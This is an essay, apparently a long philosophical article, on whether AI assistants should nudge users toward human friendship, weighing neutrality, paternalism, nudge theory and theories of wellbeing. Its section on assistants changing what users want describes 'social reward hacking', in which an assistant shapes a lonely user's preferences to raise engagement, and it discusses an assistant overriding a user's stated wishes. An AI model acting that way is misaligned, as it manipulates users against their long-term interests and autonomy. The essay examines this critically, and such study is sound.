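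An assistant resembles a government because its developer writes one rule for everyone, and a friend because its remark reaches Ruth in a private conversation, just after she has described her evenings. A list of local events shown to every user in the city would hardly insult anyone, because it is impersonal. A remark prompted by what Ruth wrote is more likely to be relevant, but she is also more likely to take it as a comment on her. A developer that makes encouragement more accurate may therefore make it more hurtful.

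In some cases, though, encouragement conveys respect. Søren Flinch Midtgaard argues in *Self-Respect Paternalism* (2022) that paternalism is not insulting overall when it responds to a person's lack of proper self-respect. If Ruth stays at home because she believes nobody would want her at the book group, an assistant that suggests she go implies that she is worth meeting.

### Whether neutrality binds private companies

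The argument is weakest where it moves from governments to companies. Patten defends neutrality on grounds of fairness. If a council taxes everyone to build a lacrosse stadium, people who dislike lacrosse have less money to spend on the lives they want. He says this reason does not apply to individuals in the same way. Rawls restricted neutrality to constitutional essentials, which don't include advice about how to spend a weekend. An AI company can't tax or imprison Ruth, and she can close the app.

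Many organisations, such as churches, running clubs and newspapers, openly promote a way of living, and a free society has room for all of them because people can choose among them. Zuckerberg expects similar variety in AI. He told Patel that no single company would serve everyone best, and that some assistants would focus on information and productivity and others on companionship. Ruth could then choose an assistant that nags her to go out, and her manager could choose one that never mentions it. If every developer had to be neutral, Ruth would have fewer options.

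Laukkonen and colleagues, who include researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, want people to have this kind of choice. They propose building AI that actively supports human flourishing, but warn that it could become paternalistic if developers hide their values in it and push users towards a narrow set of goals. To avoid this, they would have users authorise the guidance, so that the assistant helps them live up to goals they have set themselves. Ruth hasn't authorised any guidance, so the proposal gives little support for encouraging her by default.

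The best case for binding companies to neutrality is that they can have power over people without coercing them. Mill warned that society can oppress people through opinion and custom as well as through law, so he would not have been reassured that nobody was forcing Ruth to do anything. AI assistants also reach an unusually large number of people. More than a billion people a month use standalone AI systems, according to Laukkonen and colleagues, and Zuckerberg said in 2025 that Meta's assistant alone had almost a billion monthly users. Use is also concentrated, since most of the companion users in the Elon University survey relied on ChatGPT. An assistant's users all get their answers from a few versions of the same model, whereas a church with a billion members would have many thousands of ministers who disagreed with each other.

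The freedom to leave protects people only if they notice a reason to leave. Stray describes an experiment from early 2024 in which Yujin Potter and colleagues had people talk about politics with several language models. The researchers told the models to include their own "subjective thoughts", but did not tell them to persuade anyone. Afterwards, participants of all political leanings were more likely to say they would vote for Joe Biden, by up to two percentage points. Few could have noticed so small a shift in themselves. How often people see their friends may be harder to influence than how they say they will vote, but if an assistant made its users 2% less likely to ring a friend, hardly anyone would switch to a rival because of it.

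Zuckerberg made two remarks in the same interview that strengthen this case. He said that models "encode values and ways of thinking about the world", and recalled French users telling Meta that an early Llama model sounded like an American who had learned French. He also looked forward to assistants that can refer to something a user said two years ago. Ruth might find that memory useful, but she would lose it if she left. Her conversations are also private, so critics can't object to what the assistant tells her as they could to a newspaper column.

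These points support a duty of neutrality that is stronger the more people a company reaches and the less those people have chosen to be advised on how to live. A small companion app that advertises itself as a pushy friend can reasonably take a side. The developer of a general assistant that people use for work, homework and recipes has a strong reason not to favour one way of life unless the user asks it to. This reason is still weaker than a government's, because Ruth can ignore the advice with almost no consequences. If a developer may not promote friendship on the grounds that friends make life better, it has no stronger claim to promote spending evenings with its own product.

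### People whom sociable advice fits badly

Mill observed that people can't get shoes to fit unless the shoes are made to measure or they have a whole warehouse to choose from, and he doubted that people's characters are more alike than their feet. An assistant applies a default to so many different people that even one that suits most of them will be wrong for many. Suppose that advice to see more people would suit 95% of users who mention spending their evenings alone. If ten million users mention it, the advice will be wrong for half a million of them.

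A single mention of relationships does little more than briefly irritate people who are happy spending most of their time alone. Repeated mentions are worse because these people have to keep explaining how they live, which the assistant never asks of sociable people. An assistant that asked once and remembered the answer would remove most of this burden.

Religious recluses have a stronger claim to neutrality. Catholic canon law recognises hermits, and Buddhist and Hindu traditions have honoured solitary religious life for centuries. Patten thinks governments should be especially reluctant to burden religious commitments, and this kind of solitude is also central to a person's identity in a way that Ruth's weekend plans are not. Someone who keeps her evenings for silent prayer might well ask an assistant to plan her meals. If it responded by suggesting a supper club, it would be treating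 her religious vocation as a sign that something was wrong.

Autistic people vary widely. Some are lonely and would welcome help with meeting people, so an assistant would also be wrong to assume they prefer to be alone. Others enjoy company in forms that standard advice overlooks, such as an online forum about railway signals or an afternoon spent reading in the same room as a friend. For some of them, a noisy pub quiz would mean days of exhaustion. Advice to seek company may suit them even if the activities it recommends do not, and an assistant is more likely to learn what they enjoy by asking than by listing popular activities.

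The possible harm is greatest for people with good reasons to avoid particular relatives. A woman who has cut off contact with a violent father might tell an assistant that she will be alone over the holidays and ask for a recipe. She has no reason to mention the violence. If the assistant suggests that she ring her family, it could add to her guilt or even help persuade her to return to him. Suggesting a local choir is much less risky, so a developer that wants to encourage contact has reason to be more careful about recommending contact with relatives than company in general.

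Abuse is also a strong argument against an assistant that never comments on a user's relationships. Abusive partners often cut people off from their friends. If a user writes that her boyfriend doesn't like her going out and asks for help declining an invitation, an assistant that only drafted a polite refusal might be helping him to isolate her. A neutral assistant can ask her whether she would like to go. Patten excludes from neutral treatment any way of life that denies other people the chance to live by their own convictions, so the assistant does not have to be neutral about the boyfriend's wishes for her evenings.

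## The argument for encouraging human relationships

A developer can take neutrality seriously and still suspect that Ruth would be better off with a friend in her new city. To justify encouraging her to make one, it has to show that human company would give her something her evenings with the assistant don't, and that a company whose software reaches millions of people is entitled to act on that judgement.

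### What each theory of wellbeing supports

A person's wellbeing is how well her life goes for her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* sorts accounts of it into hedonist, desire and objective-list theories. Each can give a developer a reason to encourage Ruth's human relationships, but that reason stops applying at a different point under each theory.

Hedonists hold that wellbeing is the balance of pleasure over pain. Loneliness hurts and most people enjoy their friends, so a hedonist will usually welcome a suggestion that helps someone make friends. But in the simplest form of the theory, Jeremy Bentham's, a pleasure is measured only by how intense it is and how long it lasts. By that measure, three easy hours with an assistant every night could count for more than a weekly book group with awkward silences, in which case a hedonist would have no reason to send Ruth to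 the library.

Mill tried to avoid results like this by arguing that some kinds of pleasure are higher in quality than others, and that people who know both can judge between them. In the Elon University survey, far more companion users preferred talking to friends and family than to AI, though they may not have known both at their best. Robert Nozick raised a more fundamental objection in 1974. He imagined a machine that could give people any experiences they liked while they floated in a tank. Many people say they would refuse to plug in because they want to have friends, not just feel as if they do. The comparison with chatbots is loose, since Ruth knows she is talking to software and the help she gets is real.

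On desire theories, Ruth's life goes better when she gets what she wants. If she said last month that she hoped to meet other readers, there is a good reason to mention the book group. Some versions count only informed desires, or include what Laukkonen and colleagues describe as the desires we wish we had. Ruth might not feel like going out on Saturday but wish she did. But if she knows the facts, has thought it over and wants to be alone, desire theories give no further reason to encourage her to go out. The Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* describes a common objection that people want friends because friendship is valuable, and that wanting it doesn't make it valuable. If so, Ruth could be missing something good even if she doesn't want it.

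Objective-list theorists accept this. They think some things improve a life whether or not the person wants or enjoys them. Fletcher (2013), in *A Fresh Start for the Objective-List Theory of Well-Being*, proposes a list of achievement, friendship, happiness, pleasure, self-respect and virtue. This gives a developer a limited reason to encourage Ruth to make friends even if she is content. Friendship consists partly of liking someone, so spending time with people she doesn't care about would not give her friendship. Fletcher also leaves open how much each item matters, so friends may be necessary for a good life, or a great deal of achievement may be enough without them.

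Fletcher shows that objective list theories are no bossier than hedonism, since a hedonist also has to tell an ascetic who shuns pleasure that it would be good for him. Fletcher adds that, whichever theory is right, something's being good for a person doesn't permit others to impose it on her.

If Ruth is lonely and wants friends, all three theories support suggesting that she look for some, so the developer doesn't have to choose between them. The theories conflict if she is happy with the assistant and wants nobody else. The case for encouragement then depends on the objective list including friendship, and on the claim that an assistant can't provide it.

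### Whether AI company is a lesser good

Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025), in *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*, draw on social psychology for three features of close relationships: what each person does affects how things turn out for the other, neither could be replaced without changing the relationship, and past interactions shape later ones. Ruth's friendship with Dana has all three. An assistant that remembers Ruth's past conversations offers her continuity, and she may come to feel that no other assistant could replace it. But what Ruth does has very little effect on how things turn out for the assistant.

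Ruth's friend Dana depends on her. Dana took a day off work for Ruth's visit and was hurt when Ruth cancelled. This was unpleasant for both of them, but that dependence is part of the friendship's value. Dana also gives Ruth someone to look after, which an assistant can't do because it never needs help such as a lift to the hospital.

Dana can also refuse. She has known Ruth for years, including at her worst, and may decide she has had enough. If she forgives Ruth, her forgiveness will mean something because she could have withheld it. Developers of companion apps tend to remove the possibility of refusal on purpose. Kirk and colleagues quote Replika's chief executive asking of a companion that is always there and never criticises, "how can you not fall in love with that?" An assistant can decline a request, and a developer could train it to end conversations with rude users, but it would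 still not be choosing Ruth over other people it might have spent the evening with.

The philosopher John Danaher defends friendship with robots in *The Philosophical Case for Robot Friendship* (2019). He starts from Aristotle's distinction between friends who are useful, friends who are pleasant, and friends who admire each other's character and wish each other well for their own sake. Critics usually grant that a robot could be one of the first two kinds of friend but deny that it could be the third, because it only imitates the feelings involved. Danaher replies that people can't see into their friends' minds either. They believe their friends care about them because of how those friends have behaved over the years, and a robot that behaved the same way for as long would give them the same grounds for believing that it cared. He adds that a robot that fell short of this could still be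 useful and pleasant, and could relieve some of the pressure on friendships between people.

But Ruth has evidence beyond behavior. She knows that Dana is the same kind of creature as she is, and that kindness takes Dana time and effort. She also knows that developers train assistants on what raters like, which would explain their warm replies whether or not they felt anything. Danaher could answer that evolution and upbringing trained Dana too. But his argument is about a robot that behaves like a friend, and today's assistants don't. They make no demands on Ruth, and they are just as warm to other users.

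Kirk and colleagues think it largely doesn't matter whether the AI feels that it is in a relationship, because the user's perception gives the relationship its significance. That is a reasonable starting point for studying how AI affects people, since one-sided attachments have been shown to affect them, but it doesn't settle what such a relationship is worth. For example, a woman whose spouse has secretly despised her for 20 years may have been happy throughout, but few people would want to swap places with her.

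A lack of reciprocity does not make a relationship worthless either. People love newborn babies, and parents whose dementia has left them unable to recognise anyone. So AI company is probably a lesser good than a close friendship, but people aren't always choosing between the two. If Ruth's alternative is an evening with colleagues who mock her, the assistant may well be better for her.

### Raz and the promotion of good options

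Joseph Raz, in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), gave one of the best-known arguments that a liberal government may promote good ways of living, and an AI developer could borrow much of it. Raz valued autonomy, by which he meant being partly the author of one's own life. He argued that autonomy requires a decent range of worthwhile options and independence from coercion and manipulation, and that it is valuable only when people use it to pursue something good. A government that keeps good options available therefore serves its citizens' freedom. It can do so gently, for instance by lending money to people who start community centres.

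This argument applies to friendship because friendship depends on what other people do. Ruth can join a book group only if others keep one going. If enough people in her city spent their Saturdays with a chatbot, the group might close, and people who had never used AI would lose it too. No single user's decision would make much difference, so leaving the choice to each user would not save the group.

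Raz also believed that there are many good lives and that nobody can combine them all. A hermit and a generous host may both live well. His argument therefore supports making company easy to find more than it supports telling Ruth to seek it. Jonathan Quong objects that even subsidies tend to be paternalistic, because a government that offers them assumes that its citizens would otherwise choose badly. This is a fair objection to reminding Ruth repeatedly. It works less well against a loan to the book group, which might lack money rather than good judgment, and it hardly applies to an assistant that only tells Ruth the group exists.

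### Libertarian paternalism and its critics

Thaler and Sunstein's "libertarian paternalism" avoids ranking lives. They want to steer people towards choices that leave them better off as judged by themselves, while keeping every option open. In *Paternalism and Behavioral Economics*, Sunstein bases this on research into predictable mistakes, such as putting things off, being too optimistic, and giving too much weight to the present. Ruth would feel nervous walking into a room of strangers this Saturday, while most of the benefit of having friends would come over many years. Like Sher, Sunstein argues that some steering is unavoidable.

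In *Brave New World?*, Sunstein (2024) applies this to AI. He describes "choice engines", which recommend a laptop, a pension or a dog based on what people say about themselves and what they want. A choice engine may only offer a menu, or it may be mildly, moderately or highly paternalistic. Ruth's assistant would be mildly paternalistic if it listed the book group first. A moderately paternalistic version might ask whether she was sure before planning a third weekend alone, and a highly paternalistic one would refuse to plan it. Sunstein warns that these systems could have their own biases, and that ignorant or self-interested designers could exploit people's weaknesses. In *Liberal AI*, Sunstein (2026) still concludes that choice engines can respect freedom of choice, partly through personalisation, if the law guards against deception and manipulation.

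The Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge* replies that even a benevolent choice engine moves people towards choices they would not have made on their own, and that letting them opt out doesn't make this libertarian. But Ruth's sister does the same whenever she gives good advice, so the objection needs an account of which kinds of influence are wrong.

In a 2010 essay, Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch define autonomy as the control people have over their own evaluations and deliberation. *Do nudges diminish autonomy?* (Collins, 2018) quotes the essay at length. An employer who sets up a voluntary pension plan gives her workers a new option. If she enrols them automatically because she knows they won't get round to leaving, their savings reflect her tactics as well as their own judgement. Hausman and Welch think such methods can be more insidious than open force. A driver who resents the seat-belt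 law at least knows why she is wearing the belt, but nobody would know that a government had interfered if it raised rates of toothbrushing by flashing subliminal messages on television.

On this account, how the assistant mentions the book group matters more than whether it does. Putting the group first on a list exploits a weakness in Ruth's attention, while telling her that it usually welcomes newcomers gives her a reason to consider. Hausman and Welch also accept devices that counteract poor decision-making without favouring an option, such as a cooling-off period or a requirement to choose actively. Asking Ruth whether she wants a quiet weekend or some company comes close to this. They are also more lenient where some shaping of choices is unavoidable, as when an assistant has to put its suggestions in some order, or where people would have chosen just as carelessly without it. But they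 insist that deliberate shaping still imposes one person's will on another.

Neil Levy disputes the premise, arguing in *Nudge, nudge, wink, wink* that well-designed nudges give people reasons in a form suited to the mental processes they address. Ruth, for example, might sensibly take the first item on a list as a recommendation. This defence works only if the recommendation is sincere. If the developer had sold the top spot to a bar, she would have been misled.

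According to *When do nudges undermine voluntary consent?*, the debate has moved towards requiring that an acceptable nudge be easy to resist, transparent and rational. An assistant can meet all three conditions by mentioning the book group once and explaining why. Being open about a nudge may not weaken it much, since *The effect of nudges on autonomy in hypothetical and real life settings* cites studies in which nudges that came with an explanation worked as well as hidden ones.

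Hausman (2022) later attacked another part of the theory, the standard of "as judged by themselves", in *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges*, citing evidence that people often have no settled preferences and form them when they have to choose. Workers whose employer enrols them in a pension may be content with it, but they might have been just as content outside it. Likewise, Ruth might be glad in a year that she joined the group, but she might have been equally glad if she had spent those Saturdays learning to paint. Her reflective endorsement would then be some evidence that the suggestion had been good for her, but not proof.

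Hausman still defends weak nudges, and bases them on rules of thumb about what is good for most people. A cafeteria may put fruit in front of chocolate mousse because fruit is healthier, health is good, and mousse has no other important advantage. The parallel argument for companionship is weaker because, although few people doubt that some friendship makes most lives better, a weekend alone has other important advantages, such as rest. The rule of thumb therefore supports having some friends much more strongly than it supports seeing a friend on a particular weekend. Hausman also assumes that whoever does the nudging has the authority to promote people's wellbeing. He admits that this is contestable, and it is more so for an AI company than for a health ministry.

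### When the assistant changes what its user wants

A cafeteria influences its customers for a few minutes a day, but an assistant that talks to Ruth every evening might gradually change what she wants. Kirk and colleagues argue that developers have mostly ignored this. Alignment is the effort to make AI do what it ought to. Developers usually specify people's goals, then use their feedback to check whether the AI meets them. This assumes that the goals already exist and don't change. In a long relationship, the AI may alter both what Ruth wants and how she judges whether she is getting it. Kirk and colleagues use the term "socioaffective alignment" for aligning an AI with human goals while accounting for how the user and the AI influence each other.

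They call one way of failing "social reward hacking". In ordinary reward hacking, an AI scores well in a way its designers didn't intend, as when a cleaning robot knocks over vases to have more to clean up. In the social kind, it uses emotional cues to shape a person's preferences in ways that raise its score but harm their long-term wellbeing. For example, if training rewarded long conversations, an assistant might learn to praise Ruth for needing nobody. She would then want friends less, talk to it more and rate it highly, even though nobody at the company had planned this.

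Kirk and colleagues describe three dilemmas for anyone trying to prevent it, each tied to a basic psychological need. Ruth needs to feel competent, so the assistant may have to choose between what is comfortable now and what will help her grow. For example, it might have her draft her own apology to Dana before it suggests any changes. She also needs autonomy, which is hard to protect when the assistant helps to form the preferences she acts on. Finally, she needs to feel connected to others, and an AI's companionship may partly meet that need while leaving her less practised at compromise and conflict. Kirk and colleagues note that loneliness or poor relationships often come before a strong attachment to an AI, so the people most drawn to one may be those with the fewest friends to turn to.

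These concerns support encouragement but also complicate it. People take advice more readily from someone they feel close to, so an assistant's suggestion that Ruth join the book group may work best when she is so attached to the assistant that she finds its suggestions hard to refuse. That is also when the suggestion least resembles ordinary advice. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can reliably tell legitimate changes in preference from undue influence. Their framework gives developers a better description of the problem, but not yet a way to test a particular reply.

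### A mode trained for long-term wellbeing

In a 2026 position paper, Ashton Anderson, Harsh Kumar, Louis Tay and Karina Vold respond to similar worries by proposing that every provider offer at least one widely accessible, opt-in mode trained and tested for users' long-term wellbeing. The ordinary assistant could stay as it is for coding or summaries. They organise the new mode's design around three tensions, which they label "when", "who" and "how".

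Immediate and long-term benefit can conflict. Suppose someone keeps asking an assistant whether a date's slow replies mean he has lost interest. "He's probably just busy" is a kind answer and may be true each time, but repeating it over several weeks can delay an honest look at the situation.

"Who" concerns whose interests count. Training aims to satisfy Ruth, and Dana is not present to rate the responses. Anderson and colleagues would add constraints against harm to other people and check whether some groups of users get more flattery than others.

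"How" contrasts the user's freedom to choose with guidance from the assistant. Most assistants now do as they are told unless a safety rule applies. In the proposed mode, users would pick a role for the assistant, such as a coach who challenges them. The assistant could then disagree with Ruth, but it would have to say why, and she could overrule it.

Training for outcomes that take months to appear is difficult, so Anderson and colleagues describe several training signals that take different amounts of work to obtain. The easiest is to score single replies for features that psychologists link to wellbeing, such as inviting Ruth to consider how Dana sees things. A harder option is to use a model that predicts from part of a conversation how it will eventually turn out. The hardest is to follow people up and train on whole conversations, favouring those that led to less regret. Even then,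 an assistant could reduce Ruth's regret by persuading her that she was better off without her friends instead of helping her to keep them. Anderson and colleagues would set separate targets for things like truthfulness and put explicit limits on manipulation, which should make such persuasion harder.

Anderson and colleagues answer the charge of paternalism by saying that people choose the mode, can see the reasons for any disagreement and can switch it off, though they concede that labels and defaults would still steer people. They compare the mode to trusted figures who tell us unwelcome things, such as a therapist, a mentor or a parent who refuses a child sweets. Only the first two comparisons suit adults, because people choose their therapists and mentors. Anderson and colleagues also warn that heavy-handed guidance can provoke reactance, in which people resist advice because they feel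 pushed.

The mode is optional, so it can help only people who turn it on, and someone who has withdrawn from her friends without noticing may see no reason to. The developer still has to decide what its assistant will do by default when Ruth asks for another weekend alone.

### Adding up the gains and losses

One way to decide is to compare what encouragement would do for everyone in Ruth's position. Suppose a share *p* of these users would each gain an amount *b* from it, and the rest would each lose *c*, perhaps because it annoyed or hurt them. Encouragement does more good than harm when

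$$p \times b > (1-p) \times c$$

which is the same as saying that *p* must be greater than *c* / (*b* + *c*).

The numbers in this example are invented. If encouragement would raise wellbeing by 5 points for 30% of users and lower it by 1 point for the other 70%, the average user would be 0.8 points better off (a gain of 1.5 minus a loss of 0.7). If only 10% would gain, the average user would be 0.4 points worse off (a gain of 0.5 minus a loss of 0.9). Gains and losses balance when one user in six, or about 17%, would gain.

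Repetition also matters, because anyone who is going to try the book group will probably do so after one or two mentions, and each further mention is more irritating than the last. In the table, *b* and *c* are running totals.

| Times the assistant mentions company | Total gain, *b* | Total loss, *c* | Share who must gain to break even | Average result if 30% gain | Average result if 10% gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
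| 1 | 5 | 1 | 17% | +0.8 | −0.4 |
| 2 | 6 | 2 | 25% | +0.4 | −1.2 |
| 3 | 6.5 | 3.5 | 35% | −0.5 | −2.5 |

With 30% gaining, two mentions are still better than none, but one is better than two. A developer that compared two mentions only with none would find a benefit but miss that the second mention had halved it.

The share who gain may also be smaller than it looks. *Brave New World?* describes research in which calorie labels had less effect on people with self-control problems than on people without them, although helping the first group was a central aim. In a study of graphic warnings on sugary drinks, the average person would have paid about a dollar not to see them. Sunstein concludes that an intervention can change behavior in the intended direction on average and still make people worse off overall. Encouragement could fail this way if sociable users went out a little more while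 lonely ones felt ashamed and stayed in. If shame turned half of the 30% who gain into people who lose, *p* would be 15%, and even a single mention would do slightly more harm than good.

Sunstein's remedy is to aim help at those who want it. Suppose that mentioning company would benefit 30 of 100 users by 5 points each and harm the other 70 by 1 point each. Mentioning it to all of them yields 150 points of gains and 70 of losses, a net benefit of 80. If 25 of them have said they would like to meet people, and 20 of those 25 would gain, mentioning it only to the 25 yields 100 points of gains and 5 of losses, a net benefit of 95. The assistant would miss ten people it could have helped, but it would do more good overall and leave the other 75 users alone.

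An average can also hide severe harm to a few users. If one user in 10,000 were like the woman who had escaped a violent father, and a suggestion that she ring her family did her 10,000 points of harm, the average would fall by a full point, cancelling the benefit of a single mention. If the developer surveys only its own users, it will miss the effects on other people. Dana might be delighted to hear from Ruth, for example, and the book group might survive because Ruth joined it. The developer must also choose a theory of wellbeing before it can put a number on *b*. A hedonist would count no benefit to a contented user who made a friend but enjoyed her evenings no more than before, while Fletcher would count some.

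Respect is harder to include. The hurt that Ruth feels when an assistant treats her as incompetent belongs in *c*, but people who object to paternalism think that such treatment wrongs her even if she never notices. They could try to assign this wrong a number and add it to the losses, but most would say that the wrong limits what a developer may do to improve the total. If Ruth has asked the assistant to stop mentioning the book group, the benefit to other users of hearing about it is no reason for the developer to keep telling her.

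## Reasons for encouragement that a neutral assistant could accept

The arguments from wellbeing depend on the judgement that friends would make Ruth's life better, and a neutral developer cannot act on that judgement. It may still have other reasons to let its assistant mention the book group. For example, friends may be something that almost every way of life needs, and Patten allows neutral governments to provide such things.

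### Friends as an all-purpose good

Rawls wanted societies to distribute "primary goods" fairly. These are things like income and basic liberties, which citizens need to form, revise and pursue their own ideas of a good life and to act on a sense of justice. Cordelli, in *Justice as Fairness and Relational Resources*, argues that some of what people get from relationships should also count as primary goods. Trust is the main example. A single parent who has to spend a week abroad with a sick relative must leave her four-year-old with someone. She needs to believe that this person is competent, wishes her well and shares her idea of good care, and that trust usually takes repeated contact to build. Emotional support, being owed favours and the influence that comes with group membership are also useful for almost any purpose.

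A primary good has to be valuable to people as citizens who can change their plans, even if some of them don't want it now. Hermits seem to be a counterexample to treating relationships as a primary good, but Cordelli replies that the same objection would remove every good from Rawls's list. A cloistered nun, for example, has little use for freedom of movement.

The philosopher Kimberley Brownlee argues in *A Human Right against Social Deprivation* that everyone has a human right to adequate access to minimally supportive human contact, because people who go without it for long enough lose abilities they need to use their other rights. Prisoners in solitary confinement describe forgetting facts, hallucinating and becoming too listless to read. But Brownlee does not think there is a right against isolation as such, because people can reasonably choose to be alone, just as they can choose to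 fast.

Both philosophers mainly defend access to company. Cordelli would have societies distribute opportunities for relationships, such as free time and places to meet, because nobody should be forced into relationships. Brownlee thinks that people who can already meet their social needs require little intervention. Ruth has colleagues, free weekends and a library nearby. In *A Right to Opportunities for Meaningful Relationships*, Couto distinguishes two things that social rights might protect. One is basic social interaction, which Ruth probably gets at her office. If the rights also cover opportunities for closer relationships, she seems to have some of those too.

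Urging people to spend time with others goes further than giving them access to company. Money is the most familiar all-purpose good, but a neutral government that makes sure people can earn enough doesn't tell them to work on Saturdays. Cordelli does think governments should sometimes encourage people to associate, for example by giving them vouchers to spend on voluntary groups, partly because taking part in such groups can develop a sense of justice. But that civic reason would favour volunteering at a food bank over dinner with Dana, and few people would expect a chatbot to be responsible for their civic education.

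But access includes information. Ruth can't join a book group she has never heard of, so telling her about it gives her the chance to join without urging her to.

Brownlee also warns against assuming that people who withdraw have freely chosen to. If Ruth stays at home because her colleagues mock her accent, her solitude is close to exclusion. Valentini, in *What's Wrong with Being Lonely?*, answers with an imaginary woman, Solitary Gertraud, who has a good job, leisure and plenty of chances to make friends, but doesn't want any. Valentini sees no injustice in her life, and argues that a government would have to monitor people closely to tell her apart from someone unhappily alone. An assistant has less need to pry, because Ruth has described her evenings to it. But if it searched months of her conversations for signs that she didn't mean what she said, it would intrude in much the same way.

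An assistant could also encourage relationships for other people's sake, which isn't paternalistic. In *Being Sure of Each Other*, a symposium edited by Cornelissen (2021), Brownlee says that people need to be needed, and that strangers collectively owe each other some acknowledgement, though no particular stranger owes it. The political theorist Martin O'Neill objects with the case of Captain Boycott, a land agent whom Irish villagers shunned in 1880. On a view like Mill's, the villagers violated no right of his, because nobody owes anyone else their company. An assistant could tell Ruth that the group is short of members, but telling her that she owes them her Saturday would take a side in that dispute.

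### What Ruth would approve of on reflection

A second argument relies on Ruth's own judgement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Positive and Negative Liberty* describes a sense in which people are unfree if an unwanted passion keeps them from what they recognise as their true interests. Ruth might dread meeting strangers and wish she didn't. An assistant that helped her meet them anyway would serve her own aim, and it would equally help a man who wished he could turn down more invitations. What users endorse on reflection can therefore justify encouraging them, without the assistant ranking some ways of living above others. Anthropic appeals to this kind of endorsement in the principles it writes for Claude.

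The assistant has to find out what Ruth would endorse, and it could ask her in advance. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) draws on research in which people expressed more stable preferences after being prompted to think about trade-offs. *Compass* (2026) describes software for video feeds that asks users to comment on videos as they watch, collects their "reflective preferences" on a page they can manage, and periodically reminds them of these preferences, because their viewing habits can shift the feed away from them. Ruth could likewise tell her assistant in September that she wants to see someone every fortnight, and ask it to remind her in November.

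The assistant could also ask Ruth about its help afterwards. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) recommends asking users a short question when an assistant helps them and another once the consequences are visible. Ruth might rate the plan for a weekend alone highly on Friday, then say a month later that she wished she had gone out.

Her answers would still be imperfect evidence. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews research showing that the wording and order of questions affect what people say they want. People also tend to value an option more after choosing it, especially if they had no strong preference before. This supports Hausman's doubt that later approval proves a suggestion was good.

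The argument becomes dangerous when the assistant trusts its prediction of Ruth's approval over what she tells it. Berlin (1958), in *Two Concepts of Liberty*, warned that the ideal of being one's own master had often served to justify controlling people. Rulers could claim to act for a person's true self and dismiss her actual objections as coming from a lower one. Laukkonen and colleagues raise the same difficulty for AI when they ask, without answering, what should happen if an assistant's view of someone's long-term flourishing conflicts sharply with her stated preferences.

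One safeguard is to ask whether anything Ruth could say would change the assistant's behavior. Suppose she writes that she has thought about it and prefers to be alone. If the assistant treats this as more evidence that she is avoiding people, it is allowing itself to override her. A prediction can justify making a suggestion that she is free to reject, but it doesn't justify ignoring her if she rejects it.

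Ruth might also approve of the book group and still object to being steered towards it. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), the feature respondents disliked most was an AI actively advancing a position and trying to influence its users. Only 18% opposed this, but many of them said they wanted to make their own decisions. Some users will object for that reason however well the suggestion turns out.

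### Keeping friendship available

Ruth can return to solitary weekends whenever she likes, but she can't make old friends at short notice. If she doesn't contact Dana this year, Dana may no longer want to hear from her next year. Her social skills may also fade if she practises them only on software, which keeps responding when a person would get bored. A neutral assistant could therefore encourage some contact so that she can still change her mind later, without assuming that she should.

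Brownlee cites a similar argument by Feinberg, who thought that children have a right to an open future and that an education suited to only one way of life violates it. But adults may close off their own options, and people who marry or take religious vows do so on purpose. Ruth is entitled to let a friendship lapse, but the argument gives her assistant a reason to point out that it is lapsing, in case she hasn't noticed.

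*A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) argues that an AI acting for someone can pursue their stated aim while gradually reducing their capacity to revise it. If the assistant plans a solitary weekend each time Ruth asks for one, after 50 of them she may have nobody left to invite. There is also some evidence that people's preferences shift as they use AI for company, so she might no longer want to invite anyone.

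This reasoning can also count against some kinds of encouragement. Koralus (2025), in *The philosophic turn for AI agents*, says that people should judge a default partly by how it affects their ability to adapt. For much of the twentieth century, many employees could expect a pension that required no decisions from them. It was sensible to accept it without much thought, but doing so probably left people less able to plan for themselves when pensions changed. Similarly, an assistant that found Ruth a group, wrote her messages to its members and managed her diary might give her more company but make her less able to find it herself.

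The main difficulty is that so many other options also decay. Suppose keeping an option open costs *k*, there is a probability *q* that Ruth will want it later, and it would then be worth *V* to her. It is worth keeping open when

$$q \times V > k$$

With invented numbers, staying in touch with Dana might take Ruth 2 points of effort and have a 20% chance of being worth 40 points, for an expected gain of 6. Regular exercise might take 10 points of effort and have a 60% chance of being worth 40, for an expected gain of 14. By this reasoning, the assistant should press her to exercise before it mentions Dana. It should also ask whether she is keeping up her French and her professional qualifications. Together these would fill her weekends, and time spent on one would leave less for the others. A developer that singles out friendship probably believes that friendship matters more than these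 other pursuits, even though it was trying to avoid ranking them.

The argument still has some force because friendship differs from French and a professional licence in two ways. First, Ruth can look up when a licence expires, but Dana won't warn her before giving up on her, so Ruth is more likely to learn something from a reminder about friends. Second, the assistant may be a substitute for Dana, while it doesn't offer itself as a substitute for French or a licence. A developer whose product helps to close an option has a special reason to mention this, though that reason is really about being honest about the product.

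### What a loyal adviser would disclose

Lawyers, doctors and investment advisers often have fiduciary duties, which require them to act in a client's interest because the client has to rely on them and they could exploit that reliance. The central duty is loyalty, which means a fiduciary may not profit at the client's expense without the client's consent. For example, a doctor who recommends a drug trial should disclose any financial stake in the drug.

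Erickson (2026), in *Who Does Your AI Work For?*, proposes holding conversational agents to a similar standard. Ordinary tools have no such duties, but Erickson argues that companies take them on when they design software that acts like an attentive adviser, remembers personal details and gives guidance on every part of life. The companies that build and deploy the agents would have to protect users' confidences, and could try to keep users engaged only where this was consistent with the users' best interests.

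An assistant would have to disclose a conflict of interest whenever a reasonable person would think the assistant was compromised. An assistant whose developer had taken money from payday lenders would have to say so before giving advice on loans. If a conflict could seriously harm the user, the assistant might decline to advise at all.

Ruth is deciding whether to spend another weekend with little company besides the assistant, whose developer may gain if she talks to it for longer. On this argument, if the assistant tells her that talking to it is a fine substitute for seeing people, it should add that its developer may benefit from her believing this. It can do this without thinking that friends are better. The same rule would require it to disclose a payment from a bar it recommended.

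Erickson writes that current agents are designed to maximise engagement, but this premise is uncertain because the evidence is much stronger for companion apps than for general assistants. If Ruth pays a flat fee, the developer might even save money when she goes out, and a loyal assistant would then have to disclose that when it mentioned the book group.

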